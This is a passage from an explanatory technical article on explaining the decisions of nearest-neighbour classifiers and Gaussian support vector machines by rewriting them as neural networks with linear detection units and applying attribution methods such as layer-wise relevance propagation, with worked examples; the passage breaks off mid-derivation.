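# Rewriting nearest-neighbour and support vector classifiers as neural networks to explain their decisions

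## Why nearest-neighbour and support vector decisions are hard to attribute to features

A classifier is a program that assigns an object to a class using a list of numbers, called features, that describe the object. For a wine, the features might be acidity, sugar and alcohol content, and the classes might be "good" and "poor". Machine learning builds classifiers from training examples, which are objects whose class is already known. Two widely used kinds, the k-nearest-neighbour classifier and the support vector machine with a Gaussian kernel, classify a new input by measuring its distance from stored training examples. Bley, Kauffmann and colleagues (2025), in *Fast and Accurate Explanations of Distance-Based Classifiers by Uncovering Latent Explanatory Structures*, describe such distance-based classifiers as often the best available method for tabular data.

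Nearest-neighbour and support vector classifiers can each be written in one line of algebra, but it is hard to tell which features of an input were responsible for its class. The usual tools for this either fail on these classifiers or need a lot of computation. A group of researchers based mainly in Berlin has proposed rewriting the trained classifier as a neural network (a program made of layers, each computing its numbers from the layer before) that makes exactly the same decisions, and then explaining the network.

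### The two classifiers

The input is $x$, and its $s$-th feature is $x_s$. The stored training examples $u_1, \dots, u_n$ are lists of the same length as $x$, and each $u_\ell$ has a label $y_\ell$, which is +1 for one class and −1 for the other. The Euclidean distance $\|x-u_\ell\|$ is $\sqrt{\sum_s (x_s-u_{\ell s})^2}$.

A k-nearest-neighbour classifier finds the $k$ training examples closest to $x$ and takes the majority class among them:

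$$f(x)=\sum_{\ell=1}^{n} y_\ell\cdot \mathbf{1}\{\|x-u_\ell\|\le d_k(x)\}$$

Here $d_k(x)$ is the distance from $x$ to its $k$-th nearest example, and $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ equals 1 when the condition in the braces holds and 0 when it does not. So $f(x)$ is the number of positive neighbours minus the number of negative ones, and its sign gives the class. With $k=5$ and three positive neighbours, $f(x)=3-2=1$. An odd $k$ rules out a drawn vote. (Two examples at exactly the same distance can still leave it open which of them belongs to the $k$ nearest. Barceló, Kozachinskiy and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining k-Nearest Neighbors*, settle such cases in favour of the positive class.)

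A Gaussian support vector machine replaces the vote with a weighted sum of similarities:

$$f(x)=\sum_{\ell=1}^{n} y_\ell\,\alpha_\ell \exp(-\gamma\,\|x-u_\ell\|^2)+\theta$$

The exponential is the Gaussian kernel, which measures similarity. It equals 1 when $x$ coincides with $u_\ell$ and falls towards 0 as the two move apart. The parameter $\gamma>0$ sets how fast it falls. At distance 1, the similarity is about 0.37 for $\gamma=1$ and about 0.00005 for $\gamma=10$. Each $\alpha_\ell$ is a positive weight, and the constant offset $\theta$ shifts $f(x)$ towards one class. Again, the sign of $f(x)$ gives the class.

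Training chooses the weights $\alpha_\ell$ that maximise $\sum_\ell \alpha_\ell-\tfrac12\sum_\ell\sum_m \alpha_\ell\alpha_m y_\ell y_m K(u_\ell,u_m)$, where $K$ is the kernel, subject to $0 \le \alpha_\ell \le C$ for a chosen cap $C$ and $\sum_\ell \alpha_\ell y_\ell = 0$. *Adaptive Measurement Allocation for Learning Kernelized SVMs Under Noisy Observations* (2026) explains that only some training examples have a weight above zero at the optimum. These are the support vectors, and the sum in the formula for $f$ includes only them.

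For both classifiers, $f$ is the original score, and the decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the class switches.

### Why the neighbours are not enough

Nearest-neighbour classifiers have a reputation for being easy to explain, because one can show the $k$ nearest examples, whose labels determined the decision. Barceló and colleagues call this the "data perspective" and argue that it is of little use when each example has hundreds of features. Their example is a classifier with $k=1$, trained on 784-pixel images of handwritten 4s and 9s. It correctly classifies a test image as a 4 because the nearest training image is a 4. Changing 13 pixels in the test image is enough to change the classification to 9, but the nearest 4 does not show which pixels those are.

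Nearest-neighbour decisions can be hard to attribute to features even in small problems. Take an input with two features, $x=(5,0)$, whose nearest positive example is $(5,1)$ and whose nearest negative example is $(5,4)$. The squared distances are 1 and 16, so with $k=1$ the input is classified as positive. The whole gap of 15 comes from the second feature, because both examples match $x$ exactly on the first. Someone who sees only the winning neighbour might still credit the first feature, since that is the one on which it matches $x$. A feature's effect on the decision depends on how it separates the two classes as seen from $x$, and a display of the winning neighbours leaves out one side of that comparison.

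A list of support vectors and their weights also doesn't show which features influenced the decision, and it may have hundreds of entries. *Beyond single-model XAI* (2025) argues that the distance-based reasoning of nearest-neighbour methods is easy to follow, but that they still lack a proper way to identify the most influential features.

### Attributions, and what each method needs

Nearest-neighbour and support vector decisions lack an attribution, which is a list of numbers showing how much each input feature counted for or against a decision. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (Samek, Montavon and colleagues, 2020) shows an attribution for a concrete sample that a small neural network predicted to be weak. Low cement content and below-average age counted towards weakness, and a large amount of blast furnace slag counted against it.

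An attribution applies to a single input, so it can differ from a ranking of features for a whole dataset. In *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions*, Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues (2009) found an example in a model that predicts whether chemicals cause mutations. Epoxides, a type of chemical group, raised the predicted risk for almost all molecules containing them, but made hardly any difference in steroids.

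Most attribution methods measure a feature's contribution against a reference point, an input that stands for the absence of information, such as one with every feature set to zero or to its average. The methods differ in how much access to the classifier they need.

Occlusion uses only the classifier's outputs. It replaces one feature at a time with its reference value and attributes to feature $s$ the resulting drop in score, which is $f(x)$ minus the score without feature $s$. Baehrens and colleagues cite two papers from 2008 that explained trained nearest-neighbour and support vector classifiers by leaving features out.

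Shapley values also need only the classifier's outputs. They come from cooperative game theory, and give each feature its average effect on the score over all orders of adding the features to the reference point. With $q$ features there are $2^q$ subsets to evaluate, or about a million for $q=20$. *Shapley Values* (Mayer and Wüthrich, 2025) explains that practical programs therefore use a random sample. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) gave this family of methods its usual name, SHAP.

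Gradient × Input multiplies each feature's value by the slope of the score in that feature, $x_s\cdot\partial f/\partial x_s$, so it can't be computed without those slopes. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) reports that the method's inventors first proposed it to make attributions for images look sharper.

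Integrated Gradients also requires slopes, but at many points. For each feature, the method described in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) averages the slope along the straight line from the reference point to the input, then multiplies that average by the feature's change between the two points. If the score is continuous and has slopes almost everywhere, the attributions add up to the score at the input minus the score at the reference point.

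Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) needs a network with layers because it passes the output backwards through them. Each unit receives a share of the output, called its relevance, and divides it among the units that feed it, roughly in proportion to what they contributed, until the whole amount reaches the input features. The method is fast because it needs only one backward pass. On the image classifier VGG-16, Samek and colleagues computed 204 explanations per second with LRP, compared with 5.8 with Integrated Gradients and 2.4 with occlusion.

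Attribution methods can disagree even on trivial functions. Sundararajan and colleagues consider the smaller of two numbers, $\min(x_1,x_2)$, with the reference point at $(0,0)$ and the input at $(1,3)$. Integrated Gradients attributes the whole change to $x_1$, while Shapley values split it equally, and they concede that the choice between the two is "somewhat subjective". So there is no agreed correct attribution against which to judge an explanation of a distance-based classifier. Some attributions are still clearly wrong, and these arise easily with nearest-neighbour and support vector classifiers.

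### Flat votes and bumpy sums

The nearest-neighbour vote is a step function. At nearly every input, a small enough change leaves the same $k$ examples nearest and $f$ unchanged, so the slope is zero except at the jumps, where it is undefined. Gradient × Input therefore gives every feature a score of zero. Integrated Gradients does too, because it averages these zero slopes, even if the vote changes from −5 at the reference point to +5 at the input. Its guarantee that the scores add up to this change does not apply, because the vote is not continuous. Occlusion does not use slopes, but removing a single feature often leaves the vote unchanged, and that feature then also gets zero. Shapley sampling works better because it removes many features together and so takes larger steps, but it requires more evaluations of the classifier.

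The support vector machine does have slopes, and they are misleading. Each positive support vector adds a bump to the score and each negative one adds a dip, so the slope at $x$ mostly reflects which way the nearest bump or dip lies. A machine with one feature is enough to see this. Let it have a positive support vector at 1 and a negative one at −1, with both weights 1, $\gamma=1$ and $\theta=0$:

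$$f(x)=e^{-(x-1)^2}-e^{-(x+1)^2}$$

The decision boundary is at $x=0$, and every input to the right of it is classified as positive. The only feature, $x$, is evidence for that class, so any sensible attribution for such an input should be positive.

| Input $x$ | Original score $f(x)$ | Slope of $f$ | Gradient × Input |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 1.10 | 0.55 |
| 1 | 0.98 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| 2 | 0.37 | −0.74 | −1.47 |
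| 3 | 0.02 | −0.07 | −0.22 |

At $x=1$ the score is almost at its peak and the attribution is close to zero, although the evidence for the decision is clearest at this input. Beyond the peak, the attribution has the wrong sign. At $x=2$, Gradient × Input gives the only feature a large *negative* value for a positive decision, because $f$ is decreasing towards zero there.

Baehrens and colleagues had already drawn this picture in 2009, with one cluster of examples per class and the slopes outside the clusters pointing the wrong way. They found the same wrong-way slopes in Gaussian process classifiers, a related type of kernel model, and considered them harmless there because they were too small to see on the plot and did not affect a search for the features with the largest slopes. That reasoning is fair for inputs far from all the data, but not at $x=2$, which is only one unit from a support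 vector and where the slope is half as steep as on the boundary. Even small wrong-way slopes can make the attribution of a single input wrong, because it compares that input's features with one another and depends on the signs of their slopes.

Integrated Gradients and occlusion get the sign right in this example because, with the reference point at zero, they compare $f(x)$ with $f(0)$, which lies on the other side of the peak. Occlusion has a different problem when there are more features and $\gamma$ is larger. If the input sits on a narrow bump, replacing any feature that has an unusual value with its average can push the input off the bump, and the score drops to roughly $\theta$. All of these features then receive about the same attribution, $f(x)-\theta$, including features on which the two classes do not differ. The attributions reflect how unusual the input is rather than why it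 fell on one side of the boundary. Shapley values and Integrated Gradients also evaluate the score at points between the input and the reference point, which may lie far from any training example. Sundararajan and colleagues suspected that such points distort Shapley values for neural networks. A model with a Gaussian kernel seems more prone to this than most, because the kernel is close to zero away from its examples.

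LRP would avoid these probes, but it needs layers to propagate relevance through. A vote count or a kernel sum goes from the distances to the final score in one large addition.

### Rewriting first, then propagating

Researchers in Berlin proposed supplying the missing layers by rewriting the trained model as a neural network without retraining it, a step they call neuralization. They then apply LRP to that network. *Towards Explaining Anomalies* (Kauffmann, Müller and Montavon, 2018) first used this approach on a type of support vector machine that detects outliers. *From Clustering to Cluster Explanations via Neural Networks* (Kauffmann, Esders and colleagues, 2019) applied it to k-means, which sorts unlabelled data into groups, and named the procedure "neuralization-propagation". In August 2025, Bley and colleagues extended it to nearest-neighbour and support vector classifiers.

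In the rewritten networks, the first layer consists of detection units, each of which compares one positive example with one negative example using a linear function of the input. The later layers pool the outputs of these units, reducing many values to one by taking a kind of maximum or minimum. The rewritten score $g$ always has the same sign as $f$, so it gives the same class for every input. Each linear unit has the same slope everywhere, which removes the plateaus and bumps. The one-feature machine has only one pair of examples to compare. Taking the logarithm of each exponential and subtracting leaves $(x+1)^2-(x-1)^2$, so $g(x)=4x$. Gradient × Input on $g$ gives 2, 4, 8 and 12 for the four inputs in the table, all positive.

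The original and rewritten scores always agree on the class, but they can rank inputs in opposite orders. In the same example, the original score falls from 0.98 to 0.02 between $x=1$ and $x=3$, while the rewritten score rises from 4 to 12. An attribution of $g$ therefore explains which side of the boundary an input is on, but not how high the classifier's original score was.

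## Rewriting a support vector machine as a three-layer network

A Gaussian support vector machine is already a simple neural network. It has one hidden unit per support vector, which computes the Gaussian similarity between $x$ and that support vector, and an output unit that adds up the weighted similarities. Such radial basis function networks date from the 1980s. Their output is $f$ itself, but they don't help with attribution, because their hidden units are the same bumps and dips that make the slopes of $f$ misleading. *Evaluating robustness of support vector machines with the Lagrangian dual approach* (2023) turns support vector machines into feedforward networks to check robustness rather than explain decisions, and its networks also keep the kernel's nonlinearity. For a polynomial kernel, this nonlinearity becomes part of the function that the units apply.

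Bley and colleagues wanted hidden units that are linear in $x$, so their network preserves the sign of $f$ but not its value.

### From kernel sums to linear units

Let $C_+$ be the set of positive support vectors, with index $i$, and $C_-$ the set of negative ones, with index $j$. For now the offset $\theta$ is zero. The machine classifies $x$ as positive when the positive terms of $f$ outweigh the negative ones:

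$$\sum_{i\in C_+}\alpha_i\, e^{-\gamma\|x-u_i\|^2} \;>\; \sum_{j\in C_-}\alpha_j\, e^{-\gamma\|x-u_j\|^2}$$

Each weight can move into its exponent, since $\alpha_i=e^{\log\alpha_i}$. Every term then has the form $e^{-\gamma d}$, where $d$ is a squared distance with a correction for the weight:

$$d_i(x)=\|x-u_i\|^2-\tfrac1\gamma\log\alpha_i$$

A support vector with a large weight counts as closer than it is. With $\gamma=1$, a weight of 2 subtracts 0.69 from the squared distance, and a weight of 0.5 adds 0.69.

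Both sides of the inequality are positive, so both have logarithms. Multiplying the logarithms by $-1/\gamma$ reverses the inequality and turns each side into a soft minimum:

$$\operatorname{smin}_i\{d_i\}<\operatorname{smin}_j\{d_j\},\qquad \operatorname{smin}_k\{a_k\}=-\tfrac1\gamma\log\sum_k e^{-\gamma a_k}$$

The soft minimum of several numbers lies at or a little below the smallest of them. For 1 and 3 it is 0.87 when $\gamma=1$, and almost exactly 1 when $\gamma=10$. So the machine picks the class whose support vectors are closer to $x$, as measured by the soft minimum. Kauffmann and colleagues had already used this logarithm for outlier detectors in 2018, because they wanted a score that keeps growing as an input moves away from the data. A kernel sum levels off at zero instead.

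The rewritten score is the difference between the two sides:

$$g(x)=\operatorname{smin}_j\{d_j\}-\operatorname{smin}_i\{d_i\}$$

It is positive exactly when $f$ is. But it still starts from squared distances, which are curved functions of $x$. To get linear units, one has to take the differences first and the minima afterwards, and two properties of the soft minimum allow this. Adding a constant to every input adds the same constant to the result, so the whole second term can move inside the first soft minimum. And minus a soft minimum is a soft maximum of the negated inputs, where $\operatorname{smax}_k\{a_k\}=\frac1\gamma\log\sum_k e^{\gamma a_k}$. Together they give

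$$g(x)=\operatorname{smin}_j\big\{d_j-\operatorname{smin}_i\{d_i\}\big\}=\operatorname{smin}_j\big\{\operatorname{smax}_i\{d_j-d_i\}\big\}$$

Kauffmann and colleagues proved this identity in their 2019 work on clustering, for ordinary minima as well as soft ones.

What remains is the difference $d_j-d_i$ for one positive and one negative support vector. Expanding the squares gives

$$\|x-u_j\|^2-\|x-u_i\|^2=\big(\|x\|^2-2x\cdot u_j+\|u_j\|^2\big)-\big(\|x\|^2-2x\cdot u_i+\|u_i\|^2\big)$$

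The term $\|x\|^2$ occurs in both brackets and drops out. It was the only part that was not linear in $x$. Collecting the rest, and adding the corrections for the weights, gives the complete network:

$$z_{ij}=(x-m_{ij})\cdot w_{ij}+b_{ij},\qquad h_j=\operatorname{smax}_{i\in C_+}\{z_{ij}\},\qquad g(x)=\operatorname{smin}_{j\in C_-}\{h_j\}$$

$$w_{ij}=2(u_i-u_j),\qquad m_{ij}=\tfrac12(u_i+u_j),\qquad b_{ij}=\tfrac1\gamma\log\frac{\alpha_i}{\alpha_j}$$

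Each pair has its own detection unit $z_{ij}$, which measures how far $x$ lies towards the positive member, starting from the midpoint $m_{ij}$. The second layer pools over the positive support vectors, and the third over the negative ones. (The supplement to the paper by Bley and colleagues prints $b_{ij}$ with a minus sign. The main text has the sign used here, which is also the one that makes sense, since a heavier positive support vector should favour the positive class.)

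The order of the two pooling layers does not affect $g$. Taking the soft minimum first and the soft maximum second gives the same difference of two soft minima.

If built literally, the network needs one detection unit for each pair of support vectors from opposite classes, so a machine with 100 support vectors in each class has 10,000 detection units. Kauffmann and colleagues had the same problem with clusters. They compared a "naive" network, whose first layer computes one distance per example, with an "improved" one built from pairs, and accepted the quadratic growth in exchange for linear units. Computing $g$ alone does not require the pairs, because the difference of two soft minima needs only one distance per support vector.

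### The rewritten score as a log-ratio

Let $P(x)$ be the positive kernel sum and $N(x)$ the negative one, both including their weights. With $\theta=0$, the original score is their difference. The rewritten score depends only on their ratio:

$$f(x)=P(x)-N(x),\qquad g(x)=\frac1\gamma\log\frac{P(x)}{N(x)}$$

This follows from substituting the definition of the soft minimum into $g=\operatorname{smin}_j\{d_j\}-\operatorname{smin}_i\{d_i\}$, and it implies that $f=N\cdot(e^{\gamma g}-1)$. Since $N$ is always positive, $f$ and $g$ always have the same sign or are both zero. But $N$ varies with the input, so there is no fixed conversion between the two scores. Bley and colleagues write that the network "exactly reproduces the original model's behavior", which is true of the classes but not of the scores. Infinitely many other scores give the same decision boundary, which matters later for how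 much an explanation depends on the choice of rewriting.

Doubling all the weights $\alpha_\ell$ doubles $f$ and leaves $g$ unchanged. In the one-feature machine, $g$ kept rising while $f$ fell towards zero because $P$ and $N$ both approach zero far from all support vectors, but their ratio can grow without limit.

If $P/(P+N)$ were the probability of the positive class, $\gamma g$ would be the log-odds, the logarithm of the positive class's probability divided by the negative class's. Kauffmann and colleagues chose to explain the log-odds of cluster membership because it is zero when the evidence is balanced and keeps growing after the probability has saturated at 1. For a support vector machine, $\gamma g$ shares only the form of log-odds. Training chooses the weights to separate the classes rather than to estimate how densely each class fills the space, so $P/(P+N)$ is not guaranteed to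 be a well-calibrated probability.

The factor that cancels in the pair units, $e^{-\gamma\|x\|^2}$, also cancels between $P$ and $N$. This gives another network for the same $g$, with one linear unit per support vector instead of one per pair:

$$g(x)=\operatorname{smax}_i\big\{2x\cdot u_i-\|u_i\|^2+\tfrac1\gamma\log\alpha_i\big\}-\operatorname{smax}_j\big\{2x\cdot u_j-\|u_j\|^2+\tfrac1\gamma\log\alpha_j\big\}$$

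Calafiore, Gaubert and Possieri (2019), in *A Universal Approximation Result for Difference of log-sum-exp Neural Networks*, studied networks of exactly this form, with a "temperature" that corresponds to $1/\gamma$, and proved that they can approximate any continuous function on a closed, bounded and convex region as closely as one likes. So linear units followed by soft pooling do not restrict the score to simple shapes. The units in this version are also linear, but unlike the pair units, none of them compares the two classes.

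Calafiore and colleagues also state that a soft maximum of $K$ inputs is never below the largest input and never more than $\frac1\gamma\log K$ above it. For a pool of 100 support vectors, the gap is at most 0.46 when $\gamma=10$, but it can reach 46 when $\gamma=0.1$. When $\gamma$ is large, $g$ is close to a function made up of flat pieces, each belonging to a single pair, whereas when $\gamma$ is small, nearly all the pairs contribute to $g$ at once and it bends only gently.

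### A machine with three support vectors

Take a machine with two features, $\gamma=1$ and $\theta=0$. It has positive support vectors at $(2,0)$ and $(0,2)$, each with weight 1, and one negative support vector at $(0,0)$ with weight 2. The original score is

$$f(x)=e^{-\|x-(2,0)\|^2}+e^{-\|x-(0,2)\|^2}-2e^{-\|x\|^2}$$

There are two opposite-class pairs, and so two detection units. For the pair $(2,0)$ and $(0,0)$, the weight vector is $(4,0)$, the midpoint is $(1,0)$ and the bias is $\log\frac12\approx-0.693$. The other pair differs only in that the two features swap places. This gives

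$$z_1=4(x_1-1)-0.693,\qquad z_2=4(x_2-1)-0.693$$

At $x=(1.5,0.5)$, the squared distances to the three support vectors are 0.5, 4.5 and 2.5. The original score is $0.607+0.011-0.164\approx0.453$, so the class is positive. The detection units are $z_1=1.307$ and $z_2=-2.693$, and their soft maximum is $\log(e^{1.307}+e^{-2.693})\approx1.325$. There is only one negative support vector, so the soft minimum leaves this value unchanged and $g\approx1.325$. The log-ratio gives the same result, $\log(0.618/0.164)\approx1.325$.

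The table lists both scores from the decision boundary to a point beyond the support vector at $(2,0)$. Slopes are with respect to the first feature.

| Input $x$ | $f(x)$ | $z_1$ | $z_2$ | $g(x)$ | Slope of $f$ | Slope of $g$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 0 | −0.693 | −0.693 | 0 | 0.54 | 2.00 |
| (1.5, 0.5) | 0.453 | 1.307 | −2.693 | 1.325 | 1.07 | 3.93 |
| (2, 0) | 0.964 | 3.307 | −4.693 | 3.307 | 0.15 | 4.00 |
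| (2.5, 0) | 0.775 | 5.307 | −4.693 | 5.307 | −0.76 | 4.00 |

At $(2.5,0)$, just past the bump at $(2,0)$, the slope of $f$ is about −0.76, which has the same wrong sign as in the one-feature machine. The slope of $g$ there is +4.0. It is a weighted average of the two detection units' slopes in this feature, 4 and 0, and $z_1$ has nearly all the weight because it is much larger than $z_2$.

The row for $(1,1)$ shows why the pooling has to be soft. Both detection units are negative there, yet the input lies on the boundary, because two similarities of $e^{-2}$ with weight 1 exactly balance one with weight 2. The soft maximum correctly gives $\log(\frac12+\frac12)=0$. At $(1.1,1.1)$ both units are −0.293, but the machine's decision is positive, with $f\approx0.09$ and $g=0.4$. An ordinary maximum would give −0.293 and the wrong class, because it doesn't add the contributions of the two positive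 support vectors, which outweigh the negative one only when combined.

### The offset

Most support vector machines have a nonzero offset $\theta$, and the derivation can absorb it. A positive $\theta$ joins the positive kernel sum as one more positive term, and a negative $\theta$ joins the negative sum as $|\theta|$. Both sides of the inequality stay positive, the logarithms go through as before, and $g$ still has the same sign as $f$:

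$$g(x)=\frac1\gamma\log\frac{P(x)+\theta}{N(x)}\ \ (\theta>0),\qquad g(x)=\frac1\gamma\log\frac{P(x)}{N(x)+|\theta|}\ \ (\theta<0)$$

In the network, the offset adds the constant $d_0=-\frac1\gamma\log|\theta|$ to the pool of the class that it favours. This constant has to form pairs with the support vectors of the other class, and here the cancellation fails. For $\theta>0$ the new units are

$$z_{0j}=d_j-d_0=\|x-u_j\|^2+\tfrac1\gamma\log\frac{\theta}{\alpha_j}$$

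Because $d_0$ has no $\|x\|^2$ term to cancel the one in $d_j$, the unit is quadratic in $x$. A nonzero offset adds one such unit for every support vector of the opposite sign.

Bley and colleagues restore linearity by adding a "virtual support vector" $u_0$ at the input $x$, with weight $|\theta|$. Its distance from $x$ is zero, so its similarity is 1 and it contributes exactly $\theta$ to $f$. They then treat $u_0$ as a constant that happens to coincide with $x$. The usual formulas then apply, with $w_{0j}=2(u_0-u_j)$ and $m_{0j}=\frac12(u_0+u_j)$, and the unit is formally linear.

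This replaces a curved function with its tangent at $x$. The true unit contains $\|x-u_j\|^2$, whose slope at $x$ is $2(x-u_j)$, the same as the virtual unit's weight vector. The two units therefore have the same value and slope at the input, and Gradient × Input on $g$ gives the same result with or without the replacement. The tangent differs from the true unit everywhere else, which matters for attribution rules that also evaluate the unit at a reference point. Since $u_0$ moves with $x$, the virtual units also get new weight vectors for each input. If $\theta=0$, all the linear units are fixed once the machine is trained, but with any other offset only those that pair two real support vectors are.

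The offset can also bring back a negative slope. If the three-point machine has an offset of $\theta=-0.1$, the offset joins the negative pool and forms a pair with each positive support vector. At $x=(2.5,0)$, the virtual unit for $(2,0)$ has the weight vector $2\big((2,0)-(2.5,0)\big)=(-1,0)$, compared with $(-0.2,0)$ at $x=(2.1,0)$. The negative kernel sum at $(2.5,0)$ is only 0.004, so the offset makes up 96% of the negative side and the virtual unit dominates. The rewritten score is still positive, at 2.01, but the offset has changed its slope in the first feature from +4.0 to −0.81.

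That slope reflects a second boundary, at about $(3.5,0)$, which the negative offset creates. Far from the positive support vectors, the similarities vanish and the offset makes the machine's output negative, so raising the first feature from 2.5 brings the input closer to a change of class. Peaks in $g$ can also occur without an offset, for example where a positive support vector sits between two negative ones. The rewriting removes the peaks that come only from the shape of the kernel and keeps those that come from the shape of the boundary.

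Anyone still choosing a model can avoid this complication by training a support vector machine without an offset. Steinwart, Hush and Scovel (2011), in *Training SVMs Without Offset*, argue that the offset is left over from an early geometric picture of these machines, and that current theory suggests no benefit from it with Gaussian kernels. Their machines without an offset were about as accurate as machines with one. They were also faster to train, by a factor of about seven on datasets of a few thousand examples when the settings were chosen by cross-validation (repeated training and testing on different parts of the data). But retraining a machine that is already in use would produce a different machine, so it wouldn't help explain the original.

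### Regression

The same rewriting applies to kernel ridge regression, which predicts a number, such as a price or an energy, instead of a class. Its prediction is also a sum of Gaussian similarities:

$$f(x)=\sum_{\ell=1}^n \alpha_\ell\, e^{-\gamma\|x-u_\ell\|^2}$$

Here the coefficients $\alpha_\ell$ can have either sign. The training examples have no classes, so Bley and colleagues use the sign of each coefficient as the label $y_\ell$ and its size as the weight. This splits the examples into a pool that pushes the prediction up and a pool that pushes it down. Kernel ridge regression normally gives every training example a nonzero coefficient, so the pools are large. With 5,000 examples split evenly, there are 6.25 million pairs.

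A regression model has no decision boundary, so the user has to supply a level $t$ and ask why the prediction is above or below it. The sign of $f(x)-t$ gives the side the prediction is on, and this difference is a support vector score with $\theta=-t$. Suppose the three-point machine is a regression model that predicts 0.453 at $(1.5,0.5)$. For $t=0.3$ the rewritten score is $\log\frac{0.618}{0.164+0.3}\approx0.29$, and for $t=0.5$ it is about −0.07.

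The choice of level can change the explanation completely. *Toward Explainable AI for Regression Models* (Letzgus, Wagner and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of an auction in which two people bid 1,100 and 900 and the higher bid sets the price. Relative to a price of zero, both bidders deserve about half the credit. Relative to 1,000, the least the seller would accept, only the first bidder contributed to the gain. Zero is often an uninteresting level for a prediction, but it is the only one at which all the detection units are strictly linear, and every other level brings in the virtual support vector.

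Letzgus and colleagues also want attributions to have the unit of the prediction and to add up to its difference from the chosen level. Contributions to a price, for example, should be amounts of money. The rewritten score meets neither demand, because it has the unit of a squared distance between inputs, whatever the model predicts. One could rescale the attributions to add up to $f(x)-t$, but Letzgus and colleagues doubt that such rescaled numbers reflect what each feature really contributed.

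They also warn against explaining a regression model by asking whether its prediction exceeds a threshold. Many functions cross the threshold at the same inputs, and most of them misrepresent the prediction elsewhere. For the auction, they list several, including the squared price divided by 1,000. The rewritten score of a regression model is another such function. Their method for neural networks restructures the last layers so that the output is $f(x)-t$, which keeps the prediction's unit. Neuralized kernel ridge regression can explain why a prediction is above a threshold, but it is less suited to explaining by how much.

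### Which kernels give linear units

Most of the derivation works for any kernel that is always positive, since the difference between the logarithms of the two kernel sums has the same sign as $f$. Only the linearity of the detection units depends on the Gaussian kernel, whose logarithm is proportional to a squared distance.

A Mahalanobis distance can stretch some features, shrink others and account for correlations between them. It replaces $\|x-u\|^2$ with $(x-u)^\top Q\,(x-u)$, where $Q$ is a positive definite matrix. The term $x^\top Qx$ is the same for both members of a pair, so it cancels just as $\|x\|^2$ did. The midpoints and biases stay the same, and the weight vectors become $w_{ij}=2Q(u_i-u_j)$.

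There is a wider family of distance-like functions with this property. A Bregman divergence starts from a strictly convex function $F$ and measures how far $F(x)$ lies above the tangent to $F$ at $u$:

$$D_F(x\,\|\,u)=F(x)-F(u)-\nabla F(u)\cdot(x-u)$$

With $F(x)=\|x\|^2$ this is the squared Euclidean distance. Nielsen, Boissonnat and Nock (2007), in *Bregman Voronoi Diagrams*, showed that the points at equal divergence from two given points always form a flat surface, again because the only curved term, $F(x)$, does not depend on $u$ and cancels. Subtracting a constant for each point, as the term $\frac1\gamma\log\alpha_i$ does, moves the surface without bending it. *Bregman Power Divergences* (2026) treats such additively weighted divergences in general and shows that they produce the same regions as an ordinary power diagram, which divides space by squared Euclidean distances with a constant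 added for each point.

A support vector machine can't use most of these divergences because its kernel must be symmetric, meaning that the similarity of $x$ to $u$ must equal that of $u$ to $x$. Nielsen and colleagues also proved that a Bregman divergence is symmetric only if the second derivatives of $F$ are constant, which leaves the squared Euclidean and Mahalanobis distances. At least one kernel that isn't based on a distance also gives linear pair units. This is the exponential kernel $e^{c\,x\cdot u}$, whose logarithm is already linear in $x$.

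The Laplacian kernel, $e^{-\gamma\|x-u\|}$, does not give linear units because, unlike in the Gaussian, the distance in its exponent is not squared. With a single feature, $\gamma=1$, and equally weighted support vectors at 2 (positive) and 0 (negative), the Gaussian detection unit is $x^2-(x-2)^2=4x-4$, which has the same slope everywhere. The Laplacian unit is $|x|-|x-2|$, which equals $2x-2$ between the two support vectors and stays at 2 for every input above 2. Gradient × Input is zero there, the same failure that makes the method useless on a nearest-neighbour vote. With more features, the difference between the two distances still cannot exceed the distance between the support vectors, by the triangle inequality, so every Laplacian unit levels off.

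The Student kernel, $1/(a+\|x-u\|^2)$ with $a>0$, fails at a different step. Its reciprocal is a squared distance plus the constant $a$, but its logarithm is not a squared distance. Kauffmann and colleagues used reciprocals to rewrite outlier detectors, which have only one class of support vectors and so need no pairs. A classifier has to subtract one class's pool from the other's and then move the subtraction inside. That works for the soft minimum because adding a constant to all its inputs adds the same constant to the result. The reciprocal of a sum of reciprocals doesn't have this property, so the squared distances can't be subtracted in pairs and their quadratic terms remain.

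## Rewriting a nearest-neighbour vote as a three-layer network

A majority vote among $k$ neighbours is equivalent to comparing two distances, one for each class. These distances can't be derived by taking logarithms of exponentials, as they were for the support vector machine, because the vote is a count and contains no exponentials.

### The two examples that decide a vote

Let $k$ be odd and write it as $k=2q-1$, so that $q$ is the smallest possible majority. For $k=3$, $q$ is 2, and for $k=5$ it is 3. If no two distances are equal, the positive class wins exactly when the $q$-th nearest positive example is closer to $x$ than the $q$-th nearest negative example.

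Barceló and colleagues prove this by imagining a ball that grows around $x$, taking in training examples one at a time, until it holds $q$ examples of one class. Suppose this is the positive class. The ball then holds $q$ positive examples and at most $q-1$ negative ones, so at most $2q-1=k$ examples in total. All of them are therefore among the $k$ nearest, and the $q$ positive votes are a majority. If the negative class reaches $q$ first, it wins for the same reason.

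The rule is much older than the work on explanations. In *k_n-nearest neighbor classification*, Goldstein (1972) studied a classifier that sorts the examples of each class separately by distance from the input, then compares the examples at a fixed position in the two lists. Goldstein notes in the abstract that this is equivalent to majority voting. Bley and colleagues contributed the step of turning the comparison into a network with linear units.

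### From ranked distances to linear units

The network needs two new operations. The ranked minimum $\operatorname{rmin}^q$ returns the $q$-th smallest of a set of values, and the ranked maximum $\operatorname{rmax}^q$ returns the $q$-th largest. A value that occurs twice takes up two places in the ranking. Squaring the distances does not change their order, so the rewritten score can be the difference between two squared distances:

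$$g(x)=\operatorname{rmin}^q_{j\in C_-}\{\|x-u_j\|^2\}-\operatorname{rmin}^q_{i\in C_+}\{\|x-u_i\|^2\}$$

Here $C_+$ and $C_-$ contain all the positive and negative training examples, since a nearest-neighbour classifier has no support vectors to select. The score is positive exactly when the positive class wins the vote.

The subtraction moves inside just as it did for the soft minimum, because a constant added to every value also shifts the $q$-th smallest, and negating the values turns the $q$-th smallest into the $q$-th largest. Again $\|x\|^2$ cancels within each pair, and the result is

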